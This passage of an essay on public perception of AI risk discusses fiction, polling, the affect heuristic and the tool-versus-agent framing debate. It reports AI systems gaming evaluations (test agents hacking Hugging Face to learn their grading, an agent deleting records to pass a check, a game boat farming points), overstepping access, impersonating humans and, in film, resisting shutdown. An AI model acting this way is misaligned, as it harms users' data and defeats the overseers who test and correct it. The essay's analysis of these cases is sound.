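Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed their position after several incidents in the summer of 2026. In the most prominent one, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The agents caused this harm autonomously and during a test, before the stage where the original essay had placed most of the risk. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little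 attention to the dangers of development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan still keep the framework. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, so the public found out about the problem early, as one would expect if AI's dangers grow gradually. They regard the incidents as mainly a failure of security, and think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

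They may well be right about that, but they also write that better methods will be necessary as agents improve, and that agents can hack autonomously. Electricity can leak through a gap in its insulation, but it doesn't try to find out how it is being graded. Someone who treats AI as a tool can recommend stronger security, but then has to explain why this tool keeps trying to get past it.

The two men had always allowed for one kind of break with the past. In their 2025 guide, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI began to improve itself, which they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was telling a conference of AI researchers to take self-improvement seriously, though he was not very worried about it. He defended the framework as correct "unless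 and until" such a break occurs. Precedent therefore describes what will happen if AI remains like earlier technologies, but other evidence is needed to judge whether it will.

### Machines that rebel

Machines have been turning on people in fiction for more than a century. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory makes artificial workers who rise up and kill all but one human being. The workers are obedient at first, but they rebel after one of the factory's scientists makes some of them more human at the request of a woman who pities them.

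Isaac Asimov was tired of this plot by the time he began writing about robots. He thought it foolish to fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers, and he called this fear the "Frankenstein complex." He too argued from precedent, saying that people would build safeguards into robots just as they put hilts on knives and insulation on wires. His own safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which roughly require a robot to keep humans from harm, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority.

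But Asimov needed plots too, and he found them in the ways his laws could go wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. The man who gave the order gave it casually, and the selenium pool is dangerous to the robot. So the robot circles the pool at the distance where the pull of the order exactly balances the pull of self-protection, while the men's time runs out. It has no grudge against them. The story is nearer to Wiener's bottle factory than to *R.U.R.*

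The most famous film villains also resist being shut down, partly for the same reason as the coffee robot. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL 9000 learns that two astronauts mean to disconnect it, and kills most of the crew. It explains that the mission is too important to let them jeopardise it. Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, attacks humanity after its operators try to shut it down. Audiences may also see feelings in these computers, but a film poster of a red-eyed metal skull doesn't show their reason to resist.

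In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*, a report produced with researchers from Cambridge. It found that popular English-language stories about AI tended to exaggerate hopes and fears about the technology and to give AI a human-like body. The researchers worried that these stories would lead to misinformed debate and bad decisions about funding and regulation.

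Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then surveyed just over a thousand Britons for *Scary Robots* (2019), asking about eight common stories of what AI would do, four hopeful and four fearful. The best-known were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would make life longer. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, while 42% could give a plausible definition.

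These answers are now mostly of historical interest, because people gave them before they could talk to a chatbot. But they show that the British public already knew and disliked the story of machines overtaking people. Other countries have different stories, and *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Cave and Dihal, covers many of them. One of Japan's best-loved robots, Astro Boy, is a hero who protects people.

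### Easy to imagine, or easy to dismiss

Some people think fiction helps the public take the threat seriously, because people have already seen it happen on screen. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* when reporters asked him about AI, didn't need anyone to explain loss of control to him. The influence of fiction would also fit YouGov's finding that fewer people worried about "a technology" ending the human race than about AI doing so.

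Others think fiction makes the threat easier to dismiss, because anyone who describes it sounds like they are describing a film. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen traces the fear of AI back through *The Terminator* and *Frankenstein* to the Greek myth of Prometheus, and treats it as an old superstition. He is right that films are poor evidence, since they need something to go wrong to hold an audience. But the existence of a myth isn't evidence against a danger either, just as the flood myths found in many cultures are no reason to stop building dykes.

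The two effects could also occur together. Someone who has seen the films can easily picture a robot that hates people and see that there are none in the street. They may then conclude that the danger is imaginary without ever considering a program that deletes records to pass a test.

An experiment published in 1985 suggests how that might work. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Students who had to imagine familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who had to imagine obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. If people judge AI the same way, films could make a robot army seem more likely, while trying to picture ordinary software causing harm on its own could make that seem less likely, because software has no face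 and makes no noise.

Studies specifically about robots have had mixed results. In a survey of 379 older adults, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) found that those who could recall more robots from films and television were less anxious about robots. That may be because so many fictional robots are likeable, or because people who are afraid of robots avoid films about them. Young and Carpenter (2018) asked Americans about autonomous weapons and found more opposition among those who had seen more films with frightening armed machines. Reminding the keenest viewers about these films before asking their opinion of the weapons made the link stronger.

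Because the reminder was an experimental treatment, this is some evidence that fiction can increase alarm. But people can oppose a weapon because of what a government might do with it, without believing that it will act on its own. None of these experiments shows whether fiction makes autonomous harm more or less credible. To find out, researchers would have to give people a real warning about AI, with and without a reminder of the films, and ask whether they believed it.

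*The China Syndrome*, a film about a company that covers up safety faults at a nuclear reactor, opened in March 1979, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody at the time but badly damaged the nuclear industry. No one can say how much of the public's reaction was due to the film. The influence of fiction on the public's reaction to AI is just as hard to isolate, because decades of films about AI came before the incidents of 2026.

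### Frankenstein in September

JD Vance, the American vice president, described AI in both frightening and reassuring terms in autumn 2026. In an Axios report of September 2, Lotz's *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he sounded almost superstitious about the technology. Within two weeks he said that Americans "should not be scared", according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026).

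He brought up Frankenstein on the All-In Podcast, after Amodei called for a slower pace. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reports that he asked why people at the frontier of AI were announcing that they had built Frankenstein and then proposing "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them. If it was too late for that, he said, they should build defences and give them to the companies that needed them.

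In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist who abandons his creature, so Vance's emphasis on the makers is closer to the book than most uses of the name. Vance started with a creature that its makers couldn't control, but when he came to what people needed defending against, he described a "cyber hacking tool" that had come out of Anthropic's newest models. People usually fear a hacking tool because of what hackers will do with it, and that kind of misuse doesn't require an AI that its makers can't control.

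Journalists interpreted Vance's Frankenstein remark differently. CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) presented it as a warning, in a headline that also mentioned an apparently rebellious AI. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called it a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy. Neither article shows what listeners concluded, but people who wanted to raise the alarm and people who doubted that Vance was alarmed could evidently both use the remark.

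The monster image didn't lead to a clear position on rules either. Sunil reports that Vance called the AI companies' efforts to seek regulation a "Trojan horse". Yet *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that he wants Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China.

By October Vance had found a different comparison. Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) ("Vance compared attempts to regulate AI with measures during the COVID-19 pandemic") reports that he likened the furore over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the authorities' response to the virus. His precedent is a government policy, not a technology. People who resented the lockdowns can transfer that resentment to AI rules without judging what AI might do, though someone who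 lost a parent to the virus may take the comparison as a reason to act sooner.

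## How expected benefits affect the perception of danger

A woman who hopes that AI will find a cure for her father's illness may be unwilling to believe that AI could also turn on people. Or she may think both are possible, and hope that the cure comes first. The claim that people accept a technology's benefits more easily than an active threat from it depends partly on which reaction is more common. If hope and fear about AI are opposite ends of one attitude, good news about AI makes the threat harder to believe. If they are separate attitudes, people can feel both at once, and good news will do little to calm them.

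### Beneficial tools and awesome thinking machines

Researchers first studied this when few people had ever seen a computer. *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (Robert S. Lee, 1970) analysed a national survey in which about 3,000 American adults agreed or disagreed with statements about computers. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) dates the survey to 1963. Using factor analysis, Lee found two outlooks. In one, the computer was a beneficial tool that people use for their own purposes in science, business and spaceflight. In the other, it was an "awesome thinking machine", more or less autonomous and able to outdo the people who built it.

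The two outlooks were independent, so you couldn't tell from someone's belief that computers were a great help to scientists whether they also thought of them as autonomous thinking machines. This is evidence against the idea that valuing a technology as a tool prevents people from seeing it as anything else. It also shows that the idea of a computer as something like an agent was familiar enough in 1963 to form a recognisable outlook, although factor analysis doesn't show how many people held it.

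Lee's outlooks also differ slightly from benefit and threat. "Awesome" can express admiration, and someone who thinks a machine can outthink people may find this thrilling.

Perry Morrison repeated Lee's survey in Australia for *A Survey of Attitudes toward Computers* (1983), using students at the University of New England. The largest factor in Lee's results was the view of computers as a beneficial tool. In Morrison's, it was a negative factor that combined fears that computers would put people out of work, dehumanise them, prove unreliable and have power over their lives. This difference does not show that the public had become more frightened of computers, because the largest factor is the one on which people's answers differ most. If every student had been equally terrified, that fear would have explained none of the differences between them. Morrison's students did express a good deal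 of concern, but this may be because they were younger than Lee's sample and lived in another country.

They may not have been worried about machines with goals, either. A computer can have power over someone's life because a bank uses it to refuse loans, whether or not anyone thinks the computer wants anything.

A survey at the same university separates these worries better. In *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, Noble and O'Connor (1986) put 15 statements about computers, some borrowed from Lee, to users of the library's new electronic catalogue and got 271 usable sets of answers. On a scale where lower numbers meant more agreement, the average answer was 3.1 for the statement that computers "can be used for evil purposes if they fall into the wrong hands" and 5.7 for the statement that they "have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter". So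 even in 1984, people found it much easier to believe that computers could be misused than that they had minds of their own, as most of the public still did in the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026.

Noble and O'Connor also found two factors, which they called distrust and positive acceptance. A loading, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely a statement follows a factor.

| Statement | Distrust | Positive acceptance |
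|---|---|---|
| Computers will bring a better way of life for the average person | −0.32 | 0.63 |
| The individual will not count for much anymore | 0.61 | −0.34 |
| Computers can be used for evil purposes | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Computers have their own minds | 0.61 | 0.06 |

People who expected computers to make life better were less likely to think that the individual would stop mattering. But people who were enthusiastic about computers were about as likely as anyone else to believe that computers could be used for evil, or that machines could have minds of their own.

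The factor analysis that Noble and O'Connor used keeps the factors uncorrelated by design, so it can't show that distrust and acceptance are independent. People at a library terminal may also have agreed that computers have their own minds because the catalogue had just failed to find their book.

Brock and Sulsky (1994), in *Attitudes Toward Computers*, used confirmatory factor analysis, a stricter method in which researchers predict which answers will go together and then check whether they do. They too found two distinct beliefs, that the computer is a beneficial tool and that it is an autonomous entity. Both beliefs were related to how much people used computers.

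Distinct beliefs can still influence each other. In *Anthropocentrism and Anthropomorphism Towards Computers*, a study in South Africa, Raffray (1997) measured how strongly people believed that computers can think, be self-aware or have feelings. Those who believed this more strongly liked computers less, while those who valued computers for what they do for human beings liked them more. The idea of a thinking computer may put people off, or people who already dislike computers may be more inclined to suspect that computers can think.

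### Liking a thing and judging its risks

Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for people's tendency to judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by whether they like it. If people judge technologies this way, those who see a technology as more beneficial should also see it as less dangerous. For example, a man who wonders whether food preservatives are dangerous probably doesn't know much about their chemistry, but he knows how he feels about them and can use that feeling to answer quickly. If he then considers whether preservatives are useful, he can answer from the same feeling.

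In *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (1994), Alhakami and Slovic found that people who rated a technology's benefits as high tended to rate its risks as low, and that this relation was linked to whether they thought well or badly of the technology overall. This is odd because, in reality, we would expect high risk to come with high benefit. People accept the risks of surgery because it does so much good, but they soon abandon a dangerous treatment that helps nobody.

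A correlation can't show that the feeling comes first, so Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues ran two experiments for *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one, they gave some students very little time to answer, reasoning that people in a hurry rely more on their feelings. The inverse relation was stronger in these students' answers. In the other, students read a short text that described either the benefits or the risks of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives as high or low. Students who read only that the benefits were high tended to lower their rating of the risks, and those who read only that the risks were low tended to raise their rating of the benefits.

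In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021), Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues tested about 1,500 people in a repeat of an earlier experiment. They again found that reading about a technology's risks made people think it was less beneficial.

Feeling may not be the whole explanation. Someone who reads that natural gas is very useful could reasonably infer that engineers have worked hard to make it safe, since so many people depend on it, and lower her estimate of the risk without liking gas any better. The time-pressure experiment is harder to explain this way, because inferring this should take longer than consulting a feeling.

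If people judge AI by the affect heuristic, they can dismiss an active threat without considering whether AI is an agent. Suppose a chatbot has just written a tenant an excellent letter to his landlord, and a pollster asks him whether AI could harm people on its own. The idea seems far-fetched to him because he is pleased with AI. The heuristic would also work in the other direction, so some of the fear in the autumn polls could come from a general dislike of AI.

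However, natural gas and preservatives don't choose their own actions, and with AI there is good reason to expect benefit and danger to rise together. Heating a house more cheaply doesn't make gas more likely to explode, but an AI system that can plan and run a search for new drugs without help can presumably also pursue other goals without help. Someone who reasons this way should see more danger the more benefit she expects. By this reasoning, AI executives who promise cures while warning of extinction are being consistent, though they often sound as if they are contradicting themselves.

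### Two towns with the same poll results

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people in each of two towns, Alton and Burley, whether AI will bring large benefits and whether it could do serious harm on its own. In both towns, 60 people say yes about the benefits and 50 say yes about the harm.

In Alton, people's answers to both questions depend on how much they like AI. If we line them up from most to least fond of AI, the 60 at the front expect large benefits and the 50 at the back see a threat, so only the ten in the middle are in both groups. In Burley, the two beliefs are unrelated, so half of those who expect large benefits see a threat, and so do half of those who don't.

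| Answers | Alton (one attitude) | Burley (two unrelated attitudes) |
|---|---|---|
| Expects large benefits, sees no threat | 50 | 30 |
| Sees a threat, expects no large benefits | 40 | 20 |
| Both | 10 | 30 |
| Neither | 0 | 20 |

Opinion in the two towns looks identical in the totals alone. The difference appears when the pollster compares each person's answers to the two questions. In Alton, 10 of the 60 people who expect large benefits see a threat, or 17%, while everyone else in the town sees one. In Burley, half of each group sees a threat.

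The towns' answers would also differ if the pollster asked whether AI will do more good than harm. If people who said yes to both questions, or no to both, answered "equal amounts", 50 in Alton would say more good, 40 more harm and 10 equal amounts. In Burley, 30 would say more good, 20 more harm and 50 equal amounts.

Suppose an AI system discovers a new antibiotic, and ten more people in each of two towns, Alton and Burley, come to expect large benefits from AI. In Burley, 50 people still see AI as a threat. In Alton, the news makes everyone like AI a little more, so the number who see a threat falls, perhaps to 40. Good news could therefore calm the public in Alton but not in Burley.

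Real people are bound to fit a pattern less neatly than the residents of either town. But the example shows what to look for: the same people's answers to both questions, a large middle group, and a change in perceived threat after news about benefits alone.

### Hope and worry in the polls of 2026

Many pollsters ask people to weigh AI's good against its harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that in the Bentley University survey, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, 52% said it does equal amounts of both, and only 9% said it does more good. The large middle group resembles Burley's, but a person with a single, lukewarm attitude would also choose "equal", and so might someone who has hardly thought about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that many people take a middle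 answer if the pollster offers one. In Pew's survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

Hope appears stronger when the question is worded differently. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people in May, in which 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed, and 27% neither agreed nor disagreed. The last group could include people who expect both a cure for cancer and a catastrophe, as well as people who expect only minor benefits and minor harms.

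CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults on May 13 to 15 and asked about AI companies' good and bad motives separately. 71% said the companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for scientific and medical advances, and 78% said they were trying to give themselves more power. Since only 22% did not say the companies wanted more power, at least 49% must have believed in both motives, so they did not think a good motive ruled out a bad one.

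That overlap isn't enough to rule out a single attitude. With totals this high, the two groups must overlap, and a town like Alton would also have an overlap of 49%. The poll's breakdown by age and party is more informative.

| Group | Companies seek scientific and medical advances | Companies seek more power for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 65% | 71% |
| 30 to 44 | 69% | 78% |
| 45 to 64 | 73% | 81% |
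| 65 and over | 79% | 79% |
| Democrats | 70% | 83% |
| Republicans | 79% | 75% |

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to credit the companies with a good motive and less likely to suspect a bad one, as we would expect if people's answers depended on how much they liked the companies. But people over 65 were more likely than people under 30 to believe both that the companies were motivated by science and that they wanted power. This is probably not because older people say yes more often in general, since the share who said companies were trying to make tasks easier was almost the same at every age. A single attitude can't easily explain both patterns. Party loyalty seems to affect the two judgements in opposite ways, while something else about older people makes them more likely to believe in both motives.

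These questions were about companies, though. Someone can think that AI executives are greedy for power and see AI itself as only a tool for getting it. The poll therefore helps show whether people can hold good and bad expectations at the same time, but not whether they see AI as an agent.

CBS News found similarly mixed views in September. Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned about jobs, and they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That is a natural position for someone who expects both large benefits and serious harm.

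The Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21 is the most direct evidence on hope and fear at the height of the autumn's warnings. According to YouGov's summary, many Americans expected big benefits from AI, but concerns were rising quickly. High hopes had evidently not kept concern from growing. However, the hopeful and the fearful could be different people. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious, with independents in between at 45%, so much of the hope may have come from people who were not especially worried.

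In a March poll from the same series, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative, 16% entirely or mostly positive, and 27% an equal mixture. Negative expectations were more common, at 62%, among people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves. People who use AI may come to like it and then worry less, as the affect heuristic would suggest, or people who already dislike AI may refuse to use it.

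Familiarity isn't enough to make people optimistic. According to Gallup, the share of adults who felt at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, yet attitudes worsened. Attitudes changed most among adults under 30, and the share of them who said that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% to 47% over the same period.

People also distinguish between kinds of risk in ways that a general like or dislike of AI wouldn't explain. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. If people relied only on a general feeling about AI, they would presumably answer both questions in much the same way.

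Together, the polls suggest that American opinion is somewhere between Alton and Burley. Liking AI affects what people believe about its dangers, most visibly along party lines, but many people expect both good and bad things from it. None of these polls reports how people who expect large benefits answered a question about AI acting on its own, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about benefits and active threats.

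### What happens when people read good news

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can give good news to randomly chosen people and see whether their other opinions change. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans. They specified their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

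Some participants read that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy policies and cleaner electricity. Others read that using AI in every Google search would consume as much electricity a year as Ireland. A control group read nothing. Half of the texts cited a scientist and half a news article, but the source made very little difference.

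The texts changed what people thought about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group's average rating was 8.5. Good news raised the rating by 20.5 points, and bad news lowered it by 29.4.

Participants also said whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation. The control group was clearly in favour, averaging 41.7 on the same kind of scale. Support was 4.2 points lower among those who had read good news. The paper's abstract describes this as lower support for regulation, but the evidence is weak. If good news had no effect, chance would still produce a drop at least this large about 7% of the time, above the researchers' limit of 5%. This result combines two versions of the text. The news-article version alone showed a drop of 6.0 points, which was within the limit. Bad news raised support by 5.4 points, also within the limit.

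Even if the drop of 4.2 points is real, it is only about 2% of the length of the scale, and people who had just read about AI's benefits still favoured stricter rules by a wide margin. Reading about benefits had a much larger effect on support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling, which rose by 15.4 points. These results make it harder to argue that optimism about AI keeps people from supporting rules.

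Brodeur and colleagues also tested whether a message about the environment changed people's opinion of AI in general. This test is similar to the Finucane experiment, in which information about one quality affected judgements about another. Bad news about electricity lowered people's rating of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Good news about buildings raised it by 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

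If people judged AI only by how much they liked it, good news should have helped about as much as bad news hurt, but it helped less. People may give more weight to bad news, but the texts also differed in scope. The bad news mentioned ChatGPT and was about AI as a whole, while the good news was mostly about buildings, and readers can't infer much about the future of humanity from software that runs a boiler more efficiently. The drop after the bad news also doesn't have to come from a feeling, since people who believe that AI will worsen climate change have a straightforward reason to think it will be worse for humanity.

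One result does look like a general change of feeling. People who read about energy savings in buildings became 8.0 points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although the text had nothing to do with chatbots. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people put very different technologies in a single category called AI. If so, experience with a helpful thermostat could influence what someone thinks of an agent with access to a company's servers.

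Neither text presented AI as an agent, however. The good news described AI technologies as "powerful tools", and the bad news was about how much electricity AI uses. The rules were environmental ones, not safety measures against machines that act on their own. The experiment therefore shows that good news about a tool does little to reduce support for regulating the companies that make it.

Good news about an agent could have a different effect, because it might alarm people as well as reassure them. Suppose people read that an AI system had found a new antibiotic by choosing its own experiments, ordering the chemicals and changing its plan when early tests failed. Learning that AI can do a great deal of good might make them like it more and fear it less. But they would also learn that it can work towards a goal for weeks without anyone telling it what to do next, and some might find that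 alarming.

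## Calling AI a tool or an agent in public

A news story about an antibiotic discovered with AI could run under the headline "Scientists use AI to find antibiotic" or "AI finds antibiotic". Both could be accurate, but the first describes AI as an instrument and the second as an agent. Many people who write about AI think this choice affects how dangerous the technology seems and whom the public blames when something goes wrong, but they disagree about which wording misleads people more.

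### The case for "agent"

In a *Daily Show* interview that Margaryan quotes, Yuval Harari said, "AI is not a tool, it is an agent." He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and warned that it could take power away from us. A printing press can spread a lie, but a person has to write the lie and decide who gets it. If a machine can do both, people who think of it as a tool will watch the person using it and miss some of the danger. Harari's claim fits systems that plan and carry out tasks, but it is too broad, since a program that sorts holiday photographs is also AI and doesn't pursue goals.

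Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a speech to a conference in Berkeley that AI is more than a tool. In the published version, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he remembers being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, then turning on the light and seeing only ordinary things, such as clothes heaped on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find that the creatures are real. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and accused some people of spending tremendous amounts of money to convince the public that it is just a tool.

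Clark's first reason is that AI is grown more than made. Engineers set up the conditions for training, and the result is more complex than anything they could have designed. He says newer systems also increasingly behave as if they know what they are, which he compares to a hammer coming off a factory line and announcing that it is a hammer. His last example is an AI that OpenAI trained in 2016 to race a boat in a video game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat kept circling back to the same high-score barrel, hitting walls and catching fire. Clark sees no real difference between that boat and a language model being trained on some rough measure of helpfulness.

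The boat is the best part of Clark's argument because nobody would mistake it for a creature. It pursued a goal its makers had not intended, which is enough to cause trouble. When people at the conference asked whether his view depended on AI systems being sentient, Clark said it didn't, since he would worry just as much about a system that only acted like a person. But "creature" normally means something alive, so listeners who link danger with feeling, as many of Dreksler's respondents did, may think he is claiming that AI systems are sentient and dismiss his whole argument.

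Six months earlier, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), Clark had asked readers to imagine that Ford published a paper on the long-term problems of its cars, and that one of them was "Car as an adversary". When someone asks what this means, Ford replies that it can't rule out that a car might decide to run over crowds. Clark was commenting on Google DeepMind's safety plan, which discusses AI as an adversary. Carmakers warn about faulty brakes and careless drivers, and people who expect the same kind of warning from an AI company will find it bizarre to be warned that the product could be an adversary.

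### The case for "tool"

Margaryan replied to Harari in August 2025 on the Oxford Internet Institute's website. She describes three ways of talking about AI. Some people, including Harari in her view, call it a competitor and expect it to displace people. Others call it a collaborator. She rejects both views, the second because collaboration requires partners of similar standing and a machine can't take moral responsibility for its share of the work. She prefers the third, which treats AI as an advanced tool that should remain firmly under human control and serve purposes people choose.

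"AI is a tool" can describe how AI behaves, or it can be a demand about how people should build and use it. Harari was describing AI, and much of Margaryan's reply is a demand, so a person could agree with both of them. Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues come close to doing so in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They call the systems agents, argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous ones. Their use of the word "agent" doesn't excuse the makers, because it is part of the argument for that conclusion.

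A more practical reason to prefer "tool" is that readers tend to hold the subject of a sentence responsible. "The algorithm rejected her loan" leaves out the bank, which chose the algorithm, set its strictness and could change it. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe what people build a system to do, attribute actions to people, and avoid grand words for what happens inside the machine. They admit that the results can be longer and a little clunky. "The bank used a program to reject her loan" is only slightly longer, and it is more informative.

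Their advice works less well when no person chose the harmful step. In the last version of the veterinary clinics' story, the AI system deleted records so that the database would pass its check. "The owner used an AI system to delete the records" has a human subject but is false. "The owner ran an AI system, which deleted the records" is true, but the AI is again the subject of "deleted". A writer could avoid this by reporting that the records disappeared while the system was running. But that leaves out that the system deleted them to pass the check, which is what anyone trying to prevent another loss most needs to know.

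### What people objected to in "rogue"

Many journalists used "rogue" as shorthand for what AI agents did in the summer of 2026. In *'Going rogue'*, a column in Fortune, Ahmed (2026) pointed out that AI models are now also said to "escape", and to "hallucinate" when they get something wrong. He thought this language was convenient for the companies, because people who believe that agents act autonomously will hold the makers less responsible. He quoted the researcher Kate Crawford, who speaks of "accountability laundering" and describes a shell game in which nobody can tell whether the designer, the business that deploys the system, its client or the user is responsible. But the parties Crawford lists are all people or companies, and they could blame one another just as easily if they all agreed that the AI is a tool.

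The argument intensified after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a plain-English account of the Hugging Face attack on August 29. He called groups of agents "civilizations" and wrote that agents "felt" time passing. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) collected the reactions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account dangerously misleading, although he agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked safety researchers to stop using words like "suicide" for an agent that shuts down. By contrast, Henry Shevlin, another philosopher there, thinks people who see these systems only as tools will imagine them as more passive and less intelligent than they are.

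People at OpenAI also disagreed. One of its researchers, who posts as Roon, argued that picturing "guys living in computers" will probably prepare people for the future better than avoiding such pictures at all costs. Sam Altman, the company's CEO, insists that the technology is a tool. Hurley concludes that people's employers don't reliably predict which side they take, with Anthropic as a partial exception because its researchers seem to agree. This weakens the suspicion that AI companies promote human-like language as a deliberate strategy, though individual companies could still benefit from it.

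A writer can reject the word "rogue" and still worry about the incidents. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait but obscures important issues. He also described the incidents at length, found it worrying that agents had impersonated human beings, and reported on researchers' calls to slow AI development. He wrote that the agents had taken over a website and used it to collaborate. This is consistent with his objection, because one can describe what software did without suggesting that it has a grudge or a personality.

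Calling an AI agent "rogue" suggests that it broke a rule, that nobody ordered what it did, that it has a bad character, and perhaps that its employer was a victim too. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, objected to the suggestion of a broken rule, writing that OpenAI had not predicted its agents' behaviour but did not appear to have restricted it either. If he is right, OpenAI is more to blame than the word implies. But an AI system can cause harm autonomously without breaking any rule. Higgins also writes that AI can't take independent actions, which is hard to reconcile with his own description of agents that found a way into databases when they couldn't complete their tasks.

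Seth went further than Higgins. In a BBC interview that Ahmed quotes, he said the agents in the case involving Anthropic's model were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed's column also quotes the British government's AI Security Institute, which had been testing agents that ran on an Anthropic model. The institute reported that risks from autonomy and deception had appeared unusually clearly, "without specific prompting". Both statements can be true only if "told" includes things that nobody mentioned, which is how Arthur Samuel used the word when he argued with Norbert Wiener.

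Calling something "rogue" doesn't have to excuse the organisation behind it. Banks speak of rogue traders, and in 2011 one of them, Kweku Adoboli, lost the Swiss bank UBS about $2.3 billion through unauthorised trades. A British court sent him to prison, and the regulator fined UBS £29.7 million because its weak controls had let him do it. But a court can't punish a program, so the critics are right to fear that if people shift some of the blame from a company to its software, nobody will be held accountable for that share.

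In September, the Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, warned journalists not to describe AI in human terms. "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand," it wrote, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026). It told journalists to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and who could be affected. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI enthusiasts were furious. Specialists quoted in *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* ("Can one say that AI 'thinks' and 'understands'?"; Darth Sahara, 2026) found the advice too absolute.

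The AP's advice about what to explain is good whatever one thinks of machine minds. Its sentence about thinking, feeling, wanting and understanding is less helpful because it treats four different abilities as one. Deep Blue, for example, had a goal but no feelings. A journalist who learns from the AP that AI neither feels nor wants may conclude that something without feelings cannot have goals.

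Anika Collier Navaroli, who wrote the Columbia Journalism Review column, made fun of the dramatic vocabulary with a story about a young relative. On holiday, the child got onto the hotel's Wi-Fi to play a game, because she had learned on an earlier trip that the password was only a surname and a room number. Navaroli asked whether this agent had gone "wild" or "escaped containment", and answered that it was just a child with good pattern recognition and a lot of motivation. The story is a good joke about the word "rogue", but it doesn't show that AI isn't an agent, because a child who uses what she knows to get past a password and play a game is plainly an agent.

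Archer and Suhendra (2026) make a philosophical version of the objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They argue that a truly general intelligence would notice when a command had become absurd and ask what it was for. In their view, language models can't do this, because the models only extend a story that people have begun. So they take the incidents as evidence that AI's intelligence is limited, and they think these limits are a real risk. This resembles Pinker's objection that a clever machine would understand what people meant. But Wiener was worried about powerful systems that keep following a plan after it has stopped making sense, and such a system is no safer if we refuse to call it intelligent.

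### Who benefits from the story

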